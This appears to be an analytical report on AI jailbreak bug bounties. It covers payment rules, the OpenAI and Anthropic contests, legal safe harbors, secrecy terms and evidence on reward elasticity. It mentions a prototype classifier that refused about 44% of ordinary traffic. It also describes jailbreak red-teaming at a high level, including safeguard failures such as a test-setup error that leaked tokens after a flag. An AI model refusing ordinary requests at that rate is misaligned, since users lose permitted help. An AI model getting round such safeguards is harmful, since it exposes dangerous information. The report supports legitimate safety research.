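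The GPT-5.5 round covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Cutting the questions from ten to five could have made the prize much easier to win. If a jailbreak had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. But OpenAI may also have chosen harder questions or strengthened the model's safeguards, so the two rounds can't be compared by the number of questions alone.

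On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 round into a standing program with rolling applications. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI tells accepted researchers about later scope changes, so people outside the program may not learn which newer models it covers.

The July terms no longer say that only the first universal jailbreak earns the reward, but they don't promise to pay for every one. A finder with a second, quite different jailbreak would need to know which rule applies to decide whether to keep working. OpenAI did not say in July whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000 reward. It might have doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded, because too few people had tried, or because it thought a successful jailbreak was worth more than it had been offering.

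The increase also favored anyone who had found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in May and held it back until July. OpenAI could remove that advantage by promising to top up earlier awards whenever it raises the price during a round.

### Three ways to pay

A developer can pay only for the first full success, for every distinct full success, or for partial progress as well. In a hypothetical contest, ten people enter, and a full success, meaning a universal jailbreak, is worth $25,000. Each person independently has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a 30% chance of finding one that answers half the questions, and a 60% chance of finding nothing. No two people find the same jailbreak. Under the partial-progress rule, a jailbreak that answers half the questions earns half the money.

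| Rule | Chance that a given entrant earns something | Expected pay per entrant | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full success only | 6.5% | $1,628 | $16,283 |
| Every distinct full success | 10% | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Full successes and partial progress | 40% | $6,250 | $62,500 |

Paying for partial progress looks generous mainly because the developer spends more. To keep its expected cost at $16,283, the developer would have to lower the full reward to $16,283 if it paid for every distinct success, and to $6,513 if it also paid for partial progress. Entrants would then earn the same on average under every rule, but partial payments would let more of them earn something, which should suit people who can't afford to work for weeks unpaid. A $25,000 prize might attract more attention and suit an expert who is confident of winning.

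The difference between paying only the first success and paying every success shrinks as the task gets harder. If each entrant's chance of a full success were 1% instead of 10%, an entrant's expected pay from full successes would be $239 if the developer paid only the first and $250 if it paid every one, because two people would rarely succeed in the same contest. So for a strong safeguard, whether the developer pays for partial results matters far more to entrants than whether it pays a second winner.

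Paying only for the first full success can discourage entrants from reporting partial jailbreaks. Suppose an entrant has a jailbreak that gets the model to answer half the questions, and thinks there is a 30% chance of completing it before anyone else wins. Submitting it now earns nothing and may prompt the developer to block it, while keeping it has an expected value of $7,500 (30% of the $25,000 prize). The developer then doesn't learn about a real weakness unless the entrant completes the jailbreak or decides to report it anyway.

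Paying for partial progress helps, but the entrant might still wait. Submitting immediately earns him $12,500. Waiting until the end of the contest and submitting whatever he has then earns $16,250 on average, if nobody reports the same jailbreak first and the developer doesn't fix the weakness in the meantime. The developer could get the report early by paying $12,500 at once, promising the other $12,500 for a completed version, and leaving the test system unchanged until the contest ends. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the February 2025 demonstration. This would be harder to justify for a system the public already uses, because the developer would be leaving a known weakness open.

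Entrants could also share partial results. Two people whose half-finished jailbreaks fit together would each do better with half of a $25,000 prize than with a 30% chance of winning it alone. But they need permission to work together and a way to meet. OpenAI's GPT-5 terms allowed teams and collaborators, and a team of two found the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demonstration. Anthropic's current terms bar participants from revealing one another's identities without permission, which presumably makes such partnerships less common.

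Actual programs mix these rules. In 2024 Anthropic paid for partial progress. For the 2025 demonstration it promised money only to the first successes, but later decided to give the other two successful entrants $25,000 between them. This was fair to those two, but it could not have influenced anyone who had given up because the announced prizes seemed out of reach. OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success have a similar weakness, because an entrant who doesn't know the amount, or the standard for getting it, has to discount the offer heavily.

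Anthropic's current program comes closest to paying for every distinct success. Someone still has to decide whether each reported jailbreak is really new, a problem that led Google to exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic should face that decision less often than Google would, because its program covers universal jailbreaks, which are far rarer than jailbreaks in general.

### Who can enter, and what they earn

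Anthropic and OpenAI both turn away people who might have found jailbreaks. Anthropic declined about half the applicants to its first round. OpenAI invites people from a list of trusted biology testers and reviews applications from others, who were asked for a 150-word plan in the GPT-5 round. Applicants must also have an existing ChatGPT account, so someone whose account OpenAI has closed for attempting jailbreaks would presumably have trouble entering.

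Anthropic says it limits entry so that it can respond to submissions with timely feedback. A better argument for vetting is that participants get permission to attack the safeguard, free access to a copy of it, and feedback on which attempts succeeded. Anthropic notes that the automatic grader in its demonstration made jailbreaks easier to develop, because a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it. An open contest with a grader could therefore help a malicious entrant practice.

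Even so, the public demonstration is some evidence that vetting can be too strict. Anthropic did not choose the entrants, and within a week they had found a universal jailbreak that the company could study. A developer could combine the approaches by opening contests on less dangerous questions to everyone, then inviting those who do well to test the most important safeguards.

The average pay is poor. Dividing the $95,000 from Anthropic's first round by the estimated 4,720 hours gives about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the confidence interval. The $55,000 from the demonstration comes to about $15 an hour. Pay was also very uneven, since only four entrants shared the demonstration's money. A finder who earned $25,000 for a jailbreak that took 27 hours would have made more than $900 an hour. Since entrants can't know in advance whether they will earn that much, an expert with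 well-paid consulting work may reasonably decide not to try.

Entrants also have little way to check the developer's decisions. Anthropic determines what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI decides whether a partial success earns anything. Developers have good reason not to publish the checklists, which describe what a dangerous answer contains and would help finders tailor their answers to the grader. But a developer can give each finder more information privately. For most of Anthropic's first round, finders learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. A developer could also let an independent expert hear appeals, which would cost little when a contest has only a few serious claims.

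### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize shows that the people who tried did not produce a qualifying jailbreak with the time and tools they had. For Anthropic's production version, that meant an estimated 1,736 hours of work without a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours would be $e^{-rT}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

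$$r \approx \frac{3}{T} = \frac{3}{1736}$$

or about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. The result is therefore compatible with a safeguard that five people working full time for 12 weeks, 2,400 hours in all, would break about four times. It is also compatible with a safeguard that they would never break.

The calculation assumes that attackers resemble the entrants, which is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues report that no entrant found a universal jailbreak of the version that used a first check that needs little compute, followed by a stronger one, but experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who saw only the unclaimed prize would have overestimated that safeguard.

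The system tested in a contest may also differ from the one people use. The prototype that survived Anthropic's first round refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which partly explains why it was secure. The production version refused only 0.05%, so its result is more relevant to users, even though the finders spent fewer hours attacking it.

Success can also depend on how the developer classifies a failure. One report in the first round seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that an error in its test setup had let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a defeat of the classifier. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the same error in a released product would still have given an attacker the information.

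Finally, someone who finds a qualifying jailbreak may not submit it because the reward is too small or the terms are unattractive. Entrants may also stop before producing the strongest attack they can. In its first round, Anthropic paid once an answer was half as detailed as the unrestricted model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

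For these reasons, a developer needs evidence from people who are not competing for a prize. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards between May and August 2025, while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The testers met OpenAI's staff roughly every week and received special configurations of the systems. OpenAI says they produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. They had far more help than a bounty entrant gets, so the number of reports is weak evidence of how entrants would perform. But the work shows that a developer can learn a lot by working with a few skilled testers and considering faults that fall short of a universal jailbreak.

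## What legal risks and secrecy terms do finders face?

Someone who tests whether a chat assistant will answer a forbidden question usually breaks the developer's rules just by asking. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, allow people to use its services only if they comply with its acceptable use policy. The developer can close the account and, in principle, sue. The finder faces this risk as soon as testing starts, and then reveals their identity to the developer by reporting the result.

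Even a small risk can outweigh a reward. In the earlier example, a finder expected to gain $19 from reporting a fault with a $1,000 reward. If reporting also carries a 1% chance of losing an account the finder values at $3,000, the expected gain falls by $30 and becomes an expected loss of $11. The developer would have to raise the reward by about $137 to restore the original gain. Most public programs exclude jailbreaks, so a finder with one often has no reward to offset the risk.

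*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) discusses two US laws that a developer could use against a finder. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who only types unusual requests into a public chat assistant. But OpenAI has already alleged in court that the New York Times' research into its model amounted to hacking, when it tried to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed.

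Both laws also have criminal provisions. Violating Section 1201 can be a crime if done willfully and for private financial gain, and hoping to earn a bounty might count as seeking such gain. A finder would face much less legal risk if the developer had authorized the testing in advance.

### What a safe harbor can promise

The 2024 proposal asked developers for two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbor*, the developer treats good-faith testing as authorized, makes no copyright claim over it, and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. Under a *technical safe harbor*, the developer tries not to penalize finders' accounts, lets finders appeal penalties, and reinstates accounts it suspended by mistake. In return, finders avoid other people's data and keep a fault confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

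The technical commitment is harder to keep because a developer has to decide whether to block an account while the person is still using it, and a malicious user can claim to be testing. It can decide whether to sue months later, when it knows what the person did with their findings. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet finders beforehand, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals afterwards. The private jailbreak programs at Anthropic and OpenAI already resemble the first option, except that the developer does the vetting.

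A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it. This matters for AI agents, which often use other companies' services. OpenAI requires finders who test its products' connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, to comply with any third parties' terms. Before GitHub shares details of a report with an affected third party, it gets that party to commit not to take legal action against the finder. This helps only after the finder has reported the fault, so it can't authorize the testing itself.

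A company can promise not to report a finder to the police, but prosecutors can still bring charges if they learn about the testing some other way.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and only 18% of those that don't. This probably reflects how detailed the policies are, since those that mention AI are also much more likely to define their scope (88% against 49%). The 67% is also a poor measure of protection for people who test for jailbreaks, because a clause may cover only conventional security research. In 2024, most of the safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues examined had this limit.

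The standard clause on HackerOne seems less common. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the automated security testing project pwnkit, found it in 171 of 590 programs (29%) that May. The project didn't publish its raw data. Companies without the standard clause may have written their own, so the share of programs offering some protection is presumably higher.

### From the 2024 proposal to the terms of 2026

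After reading a draft of the proposal, and before it was public, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". By July 2024, OpenAI promised in its Bugcrowd rules to protect research on model issues, though mostly without payment. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

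On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company on its platform can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include jailbreaks. A company that adopts it promises not to sue finders or report them, and exempts them from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". If someone else takes a finder to court, the company will, on request, make known that the research was in good faith.

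This provides most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but little of the technical half. Exempting finders from the terms removes one ground for banning them, but the statement doesn't mention appeals or reinstatement. It also covers only research "reported to us while this program is active". Read literally, that excludes someone who tests a system and finds nothing to report.

Finders also give up some bargaining power. Under the statement, refusing to share findings unless the company pays is one example of conduct that may not be in good faith. A finder can still keep a jailbreak secret and wait for a better program to open, but could lose the protection by offering to sell it to the developer.

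According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programs get the conventional safe harbor by default but have to opt in to the one for AI research. Adopting it doesn't change a program's scope, so a company could authorize jailbreak testing and still refuse to pay for the results. Finders would still benefit, because they could report a jailbreak without putting themselves at risk.

HackerOne also advises companies not to decide on their own whether a finder acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. Yet the May 7, 2026 version of Anthropic's public bounty policy, which HackerOne hosts, protects finders who act in good faith "in our sole determination". Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if finders follow its rules, so the practical risk may be small, but a cautious finder might still worry about who settles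 a dispute.

In the same policy, Anthropic puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks finders to email them to a separate address. It promises not to sue over research done "in accordance with this Policy", but doesn't say whether that includes the testing used to find a jailbreak. Anthropic could clarify this by adding one sentence.

### What US and EU law adds

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, which no company could have promised. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy covers work on security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a model gives racist advice. It also doesn't prevent private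 lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw it.

Finders have had less success with copyright law. Researchers petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 for AI research, and Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne supported an exemption. The Librarian of Congress declined to grant the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles to research came from developers' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. If so, developers' terms and account bans matter more to finders than copyright law.

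None of these measures requires developers to accept reports. California's 2025 law on frontier AI directs a state office to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public and developers, but a jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone would rarely qualify. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*), but this duty doesn't give outside finders anyone to contact.

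The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a reporting channel. It obliges manufacturers of software and connected devices to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties apply from December 2027. Because the Act concerns cybersecurity, a developer could comply while refusing reports of harmful answers. The Act is also less clearly suited to a chat assistant that people use only through a website. The lack of a general duty so far helps explain why so many of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied have no public channel.

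### Does legal fear stop people from reporting?

Some finders have lost their accounts. Longpre and colleagues know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, though they withhold most of the details to protect the people involved. They do describe one artist, who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees.

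These cases don't show how often developers ban finders. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but even a thousand banned finders would be less than 0.1% of that total.

The evidence that fear changes what finders do is weaker. It comes mainly from informal discussions among the people who wrote the 2024 proposal and their colleagues. Participants described researchers who chose milder topics to avoid trouble or shared results only with close contacts. The discussions left out anyone who had avoided the research entirely out of fear, so they may understate the problem. But the participants were campaigning for safe harbors and may have been more worried than most.

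Researchers' choice of models may also reflect a fear of being banned. Longpre and colleagues say that much of the testing used Meta's Llama models, which people can run on their own computers without an account. But Llama would have attracted researchers anyway, because they can examine its inner workings. OpenAI's models were popular too, despite the risk of a ban.

Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that "many researchers do not report flaws", and blame missing legal protections and the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings. They don't say how many researchers this involves or separate the effects of the two causes. It seems very likely that fear of legal action stops some reports, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

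### Nondisclosure agreements

Private jailbreak programs give finders permission to test but require secrecy in return. In its April 2026 biology round, OpenAI put all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants say that its program exists and that they belong to it, but they need express permission to describe a jailbreak to anyone outside, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, with no further obligation to them.

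There is a good case for keeping the jailbreak itself secret, because it could do harm and blocking every reworded version is difficult. Publishing the test questions could also help people who want to know what to ask.

This argument is much weaker for other facts, such as when the finder reported the jailbreak and whether it still works. Anthropic's participants can often check a fix on their test copy of the model. If the fix fails, they can tell Anthropic but not the public. An OpenAI participant who thinks the company wrongly rejected a jailbreak can't publish the correspondence as evidence. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, criticizes the fact that outsiders can't see which reports OpenAI accepts or why. They therefore can't distinguish a secure system from a developer that rejects reports to save money.

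Secrecy also makes the reward less valuable to finders who want public credit. A professional tester may be willing to stay silent for $35,000, but an academic who needs publications or a student who wants to impress employers loses much of the benefit. Developers may have to pay these people more or accept that fewer will apply.

Anthropic's public bounty for ordinary vulnerabilities has looser terms. Anthropic supports finders' right to publish and will credit them by name, but asks them not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it gives written permission. The policy itself sets no deadline for giving permission, so a slow reply could delay publication. It also lets finders report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, which the jailbreak program appears to forbid without permission.

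In May 2026, Anthropic relaxed its secrecy terms for partners who use its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities, letting them share their findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). It may be less willing to publicize faults in Mythos itself than faults that Mythos helps find in other systems. A reasonable compromise for jailbreaks would be to let finders announce, after perhaps 90 days, that they had found one and whether it still works, without revealing the method.

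### Material that is illegal to possess

A finder who discovers that an image generator will produce sexual images of children may face criminal liability. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly asking a model for certain material can be a crime in some places, even for testing, and that a company's safe harbor protects finders only from civil claims. US law makes it a crime to possess or distribute child sexual abuse material and has no general exception for research, so saving an image as proof or attaching it to a report could be an offense.

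The usual advice on writing a good report is dangerous here. Anthropic's public bounty, like most, requires enough detail to reproduce a fault. Reproducing this one would create more illegal images, whether the finder did it to document the fault or the developer's staff did it to confirm the report.

A company may also have to report a finder despite promising not to. US law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes the reports to the police. Anthropic makes its safe harbor subject to its legal obligations. HackerOne's statement has no such exception, but finders shouldn't rely on it because a contract can't override the law.

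Someone who comes across this material by accident should probably stop testing, make no copies, and get legal advice if possible. They can tell the developer in words which account and model they used and when, so its staff can look for the exchange in their own records. Developers could help by offering a form for these reports that doesn't accept attachments.

Deliberately testing whether models generate illegal content needs a change in the law. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for this testing, which they think may require legislation. A government could limit the exemption to approved organizations that follow strict rules for storing and deleting what they find. Independent finders still could not legally test, but they could report a suspicion to one of those organizations without producing an image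 to prove it.

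## Do larger rewards bring more and better reports?

Larger rewards seem to raise the quality of reports more than the number. The best evidence comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the vulnerabilities reported before and after the change. The total rose by about 37%, though it is unclear whether the new rewards caused this. The number of vulnerabilities with exceptionally good reports roughly tripled. Most were faults in ordinary software, so the results apply to AI only by inference.

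The supply elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. Before the increase, Google received an average of 1.50 "high-merit" bugs a month, meaning bugs whose reports its reviewers marked as exceptional. Afterwards it received 4.67 a month, a rise of 211%. The average payment for these bugs rose 157%, so the elasticity was 211/157, or 1.34. An elasticity above 1 means that reports grew by a larger percentage than pay did.

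This figure is based on only 27 high-merit bugs in the 18 months before the change and 28 in the six months after it. The first version of the paper gave 5.66 such bugs a month after the change, which is only six more over the six months, and an elasticity of 2.16 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 9.00. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

### What Google measured

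Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, had access to the company's internal records. They studied the Google and Alphabet program, which is separate from the Chrome and Android programs and had barely changed its rewards since 2013. Their data cover 957 bugs from 487 finders between January 2023 and December 2024.

They counted distinct vulnerabilities rather than reports, because most reports lead to nothing and one report can reveal several bugs. They also left out bugs from grants and live events, which Google often aims at its best finders. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 finders in two other Google programs, one for abuse and one for open-source software, where posted rewards stayed about the same.

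The elasticity depends heavily on which bugs they counted:

| Bugs counted | What the label means | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| All | Any distinct vulnerability | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | The attack itself is serious | 0.24 |
| High merit | The report is exceptionally good | 1.34 |
| Top tier | The affected service is among Google's most important | 7.24 |

Finders apparently turned to more important services and wrote better reports, but the severity of their attacks changed much less. The new price list encouraged this by roughly tripling the highest rewards for the top tier and leaving those for the lowest tier almost unchanged.

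The high top-tier elasticity of 7.24 is imprecise. It is based on six bugs before the change and 20 after it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44. The formula also exaggerates large increases from a small base. Top-tier bugs rose 900%, from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, while average pay for them rose 124%. If Google reversed the change and both figures returned to their old levels, bugs would fall 90% and average pay 55%, giving an elasticity of only 1.6 for the same two points.

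Economists often avoid this problem by using logarithms, which give the same answer in both directions:

$$\eta_{\log} = \frac{\ln(3.33/0.33)}{\ln(16{,}626/7{,}417)} \approx 2.9$$

The dollar figures are the average payments for a top-tier bug after and before the change. The same method gives an elasticity of about 1.2 for high-merit bugs and about 0.3 for all bugs. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the top tier and the rest is much smaller.

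Some of the top-tier increase may also come from labeling. Google now calls its top tier Tier 0, but its old price list had no column with that name and grouped applications somewhat differently. Reviewers might have become more likely to assign the Tier 0 label once it carried a reward of up to $101,010. Wang and colleagues don't estimate how much of the increase came from labeling.

### Did the rewards cause the increase?

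Total bugs in the program rose about 37%, versus about 11% in the two comparison programs. That suggests the new rewards had some effect, but three programs are too few to rule out chance.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a break in the monthly counts at July 2024. They fitted one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the change (a regression discontinuity) and the difference in their slopes (a regression kink). The slope matters because a finder who starts looking in July may not find anything until autumn.

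In the first version of the paper, the estimated gap was about 13 more bugs a month, but the 95% interval ran from 2.5 fewer to 28.6 more. The slope also became steeper, but this could have been due to chance. The revised paper used more robust versions of these tests and didn't establish an effect on the total either. The evidence for an effect on top-tier bugs was stronger, since both the gap and the change in slope were statistically significant in the first version.

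The result is harder to interpret because Google made a second announcement in October 2024, when it moved its Cloud products into a separate bounty program with similar rewards. The publicity may have attracted finders. Wang and colleagues kept Cloud bugs, which made up roughly 40% of the original program's bugs before the split, in their main analysis. Without them, the total no longer increases, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still increase significantly. A large grant in December 2024 may have kept the non-Cloud total flat by drawing some of the best finders away from ordinary reporting on those products.

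The measured change in pay is also a problem because Wang and colleagues used the amounts Google actually paid, which depend on what finders submit as well as on posted rewards. In the comparison programs, average pay rose 76% even though posted rewards didn't change. Some of the increase in the main program could likewise have come from better bugs or more generous reviewers. If so, finders were responding to a smaller increase in rewards than the calculation assumes, and the true elasticity was higher.

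Finders may also have reacted to offers elsewhere. Wang and colleagues know of no major reward changes at Google's main competitors during the period, but they could not check every program or the exploit brokers, who often pay far more than bounty programs do.

### Who responded?

After the reward increase, about as many people sent the program their first report each month as before, and most of them never found a bug. But a small group of these newcomers found unusually many bugs in their first six months, including valuable ones. Several people found these bugs, so one exceptional finder doesn't explain the result.

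Established finders behaved differently, finding fewer bugs in total than before the change but more top-tier and high-merit ones. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar decline in total bugs in earlier periods, however, as people lost interest or moved on. The higher rewards seem to have persuaded people who already knew Google's systems to spend their time on harder and more important targets.

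To explain this pattern, Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of finder. *Professional finders* treat looking for vulnerabilities as a significant activity and perhaps a major source of income, so they compare what different targets pay. *Incidental finders* come across a fault while using a product for work or pleasure. The reward must make writing a report worth their time, but increasing it further has little effect because they weren't looking for faults.

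The distinction fits the data, but Wang and colleagues had no information about finders' jobs or incomes, so they could not tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled than earlier ones, worked harder because of the money, or came from other companies' programs. The difference matters for security because, if the newcomers only switched programs, Google gained reports that other companies would otherwise have received.

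The two groups also help explain how the overall elasticity can be low while some people respond strongly. If everyone faces the same percentage increase in rewards, the overall elasticity is an average of the two groups' elasticities, weighted by how many bugs each group finds:

$$\eta = s\,\eta_{P} + (1-s)\,\eta_{I}$$

Here $s$ is the share of bugs that professionals find, and $\eta_P$ and $\eta_I$ are the elasticities of professionals and incidental finders. If incidental finders don't respond to larger rewards and professionals find 40% of the bugs, an overall elasticity of 0.2 implies an elasticity of 0.5 for professionals.

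Nobody has measured $s$ directly, but two figures give a rough idea. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* reports that about 14% of nearly 1,700 HackerOne finders surveyed earned at least 90% of their income from bounties. Professionals' share of bugs is probably larger than their share of finders, since earlier research found that the top 7% of finders made nearly 40% of valid submissions.

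### Why did finders on HackerOne respond so little?

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for programs on HackerOne. They concluded that finders care mostly about things other than money, such as experience, reputation or helping others. That conclusion suited HackerOne, which funded the research and had employed both of them, because it implies that small companies can run useful programs without paying much.

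Their data cover August 2014 to January 2020 and include more than 3,800 observations, each for one program in one month. They used regression to test whether programs received more valid reports in months when they paid larger bounties. They controlled for the program's age, the time it took to resolve reports and the number of new programs on the platform, and in some versions also for the company's industry, revenue and fame.

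In their main regressions, an increase of one in the natural logarithm of the bounty went with 0.68 to 0.79 more valid reports a month. To get an elasticity, they divided by the number of reports in the median program, which was four:

$$\eta = \frac{0.68}{4} \approx 0.17 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \eta = \frac{0.79}{4} \approx 0.20$$

At that rate, a typical program that doubled its bounties would receive about one more valid report every two months.

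The method Sridhar and Ng use to separate cause from correlation works less well for bounties than for other variables. They used data on publicly reported breaches to isolate changes in the number of new programs, and earlier resolution times to isolate changes in resolution speed, but they had nothing similar for the bounty itself. The most demanding version of their analysis compares each program with itself over time. This removes fixed differences between companies, but a program may still pay more in a given month because it happened to receive more serious reports.

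Sridhar and Ng also could not control for severity or scope. They think the lack of data on severity probably made their elasticity too low. Serious bugs pay more and take longer to find, so a month with high average pay may have had a few difficult bugs rather than many easy ones. Scope could bias the estimate upwards, because a company that raises its bounties may open more products to testing at the same time. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when they used the bounty in dollars instead of its logarithm and compared each program with itself.

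The Google and HackerOne results differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Google's elasticity for all bugs (0.21 by the simple formula, or about 0.3 in logarithms) is fairly close to the HackerOne estimate. Sridhar and Ng counted every valid report equally, so a large increase in excellent reports could have barely affected their result.

The level of rewards doesn't seem to explain much about how strongly bug reporting responds to changes in them. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was about $367, while even the comparison programs at Google paid an average of $1,783 per bug before July 2024. Yet the total number of bugs reported was only slightly more responsive to rewards at Google than in the HackerOne data.

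The kind of fault explains more. Finders responded strongly to larger rewards only for important services and excellent reports. Severity alone does not seem to have made them much more responsive, since the elasticity for high-severity bugs was not well above 0.24. Google also raised rewards most for its important services, so its data can't show whether an equally large increase for minor services would have worked as well.

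Part of the contrast arises because finders choose between targets. When a developer pays more for one kind of bug, finders can switch to it from other kinds, so the elasticity for that kind will be larger than the elasticity for all bugs together. Finders can also switch between companies, so several developers who raised their rewards together might each gain less than one who did it alone.

HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that new finders care little about price because they want exposure, while the best finders have other opportunities and respond more to price. This fits Google's later results. Mårten Mickos, HackerOne's chief executive at the time, was less worried that rich companies would take all the talent. He argued that finders need two or three years to build a strong reputation, so less wealthy companies can attract those who are still building one.

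New programs could take finders away from existing ones even if rewards stay the same. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of this kind, but *Hacking for Good*, the undergraduate thesis that preceded their paper, found that new programs reduced reports to existing ones. The question seems unsettled, and it matters more as AI developers start programs that need many of the same skills.

### When is a larger reward worth paying?

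A developer who raises a reward also pays more for reports it would have received anyway. If $R$ is the reward and everyone receives the same amount, the cost of one additional report from a small increase is

$$R\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}\right)$$

With a reward of $1,000, an additional report costs $6,000 if the elasticity is 0.2 but only about $1,750 if it is 1.34. The developer should therefore concentrate increases on the reports it most wants. A general increase is worthwhile only if an ordinary report is worth several times its reward. Paying more for serious bugs may also leave fewer of them for attackers, because finders reach them first. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) builds on a model with this effect.

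Larger rewards also look like a weak remedy for a program that is running out of bugs. Sridhar and Ng found that a relatively old program (at the 75th percentile of age) received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than a relatively young one (at the 25th). They suggest that programs need to raise their bounties as they age, but by their own estimate of how pay affects reports, a program would have to multiply its bounties by about 44 to make up the difference. That figure is only a rough illustration, because it extends the regression far beyond ordinary reward changes, but it does suggest that a developer would do better to open new products to testing than to raise its bounties.

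Some obstacles to reporting have little to do with the reward. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading finders on HackerOne, nearly a quarter of whom had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability. Publishing a policy could bring a company some of those reports and would cost far less than a general increase in rewards.

More finders can also produce more duplicate reports. *Economics of a “Bug Bounty” Platform* (2022) examines Bugcrowd during the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed the supply of finders for reasons unrelated to rewards. Oyama and colleagues cite research on the same shock in which valid duplicates grew disproportionately as more people took part. If larger rewards have the same effect, part of the increase in reports will be duplicates. Wang and colleagues would not have seen this in their main counts because they removed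 duplicates.

### What carries over to AI faults?

Google's results probably apply best to faults in AI products that resemble ordinary vulnerabilities, such as an agent that leaks a user's files. Professional finders already have the skills to find these faults, and they can compare the reward with what they would earn elsewhere. A developer that pays clearly more for these faults should be able to attract some of them, though they may then spend less time on its other products.

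Many people who find ordinary jailbreaks, by contrast, are incidental finders, and for them the important change may be from no reward to a small one. Google (2012) reported that the vast majority of the first people to report bugs under its early reward program had never filed one with the company before. The launch also brought publicity and a clear invitation to report, so the rewards may not explain the whole effect. Elasticities estimated from programs that already pay are of little use for predicting what happens when a developer starts paying, since the percentage increase from zero is undefined.

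The low elasticity for ordinary bugs could also be misleading for jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues suggest that finders may already be reporting most of the easy bugs, in which case more money can't produce many more reports. But if the supply of jailbreaks is endless, as Google's staff suspect, a larger reward could bring many more reports, most of them worth little because they describe slight variations on jailbreaks the developer already knows about.

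Universal jailbreaks are closer to Google's top-tier bugs, since they are rare, valuable and hard to find. Larger rewards should attract experts, but they won't increase reports from people the developer turns away. There may also be few people who know enough about both biology and language models. If so, a larger prize might make those people work harder without adding many entrants, at least at first.

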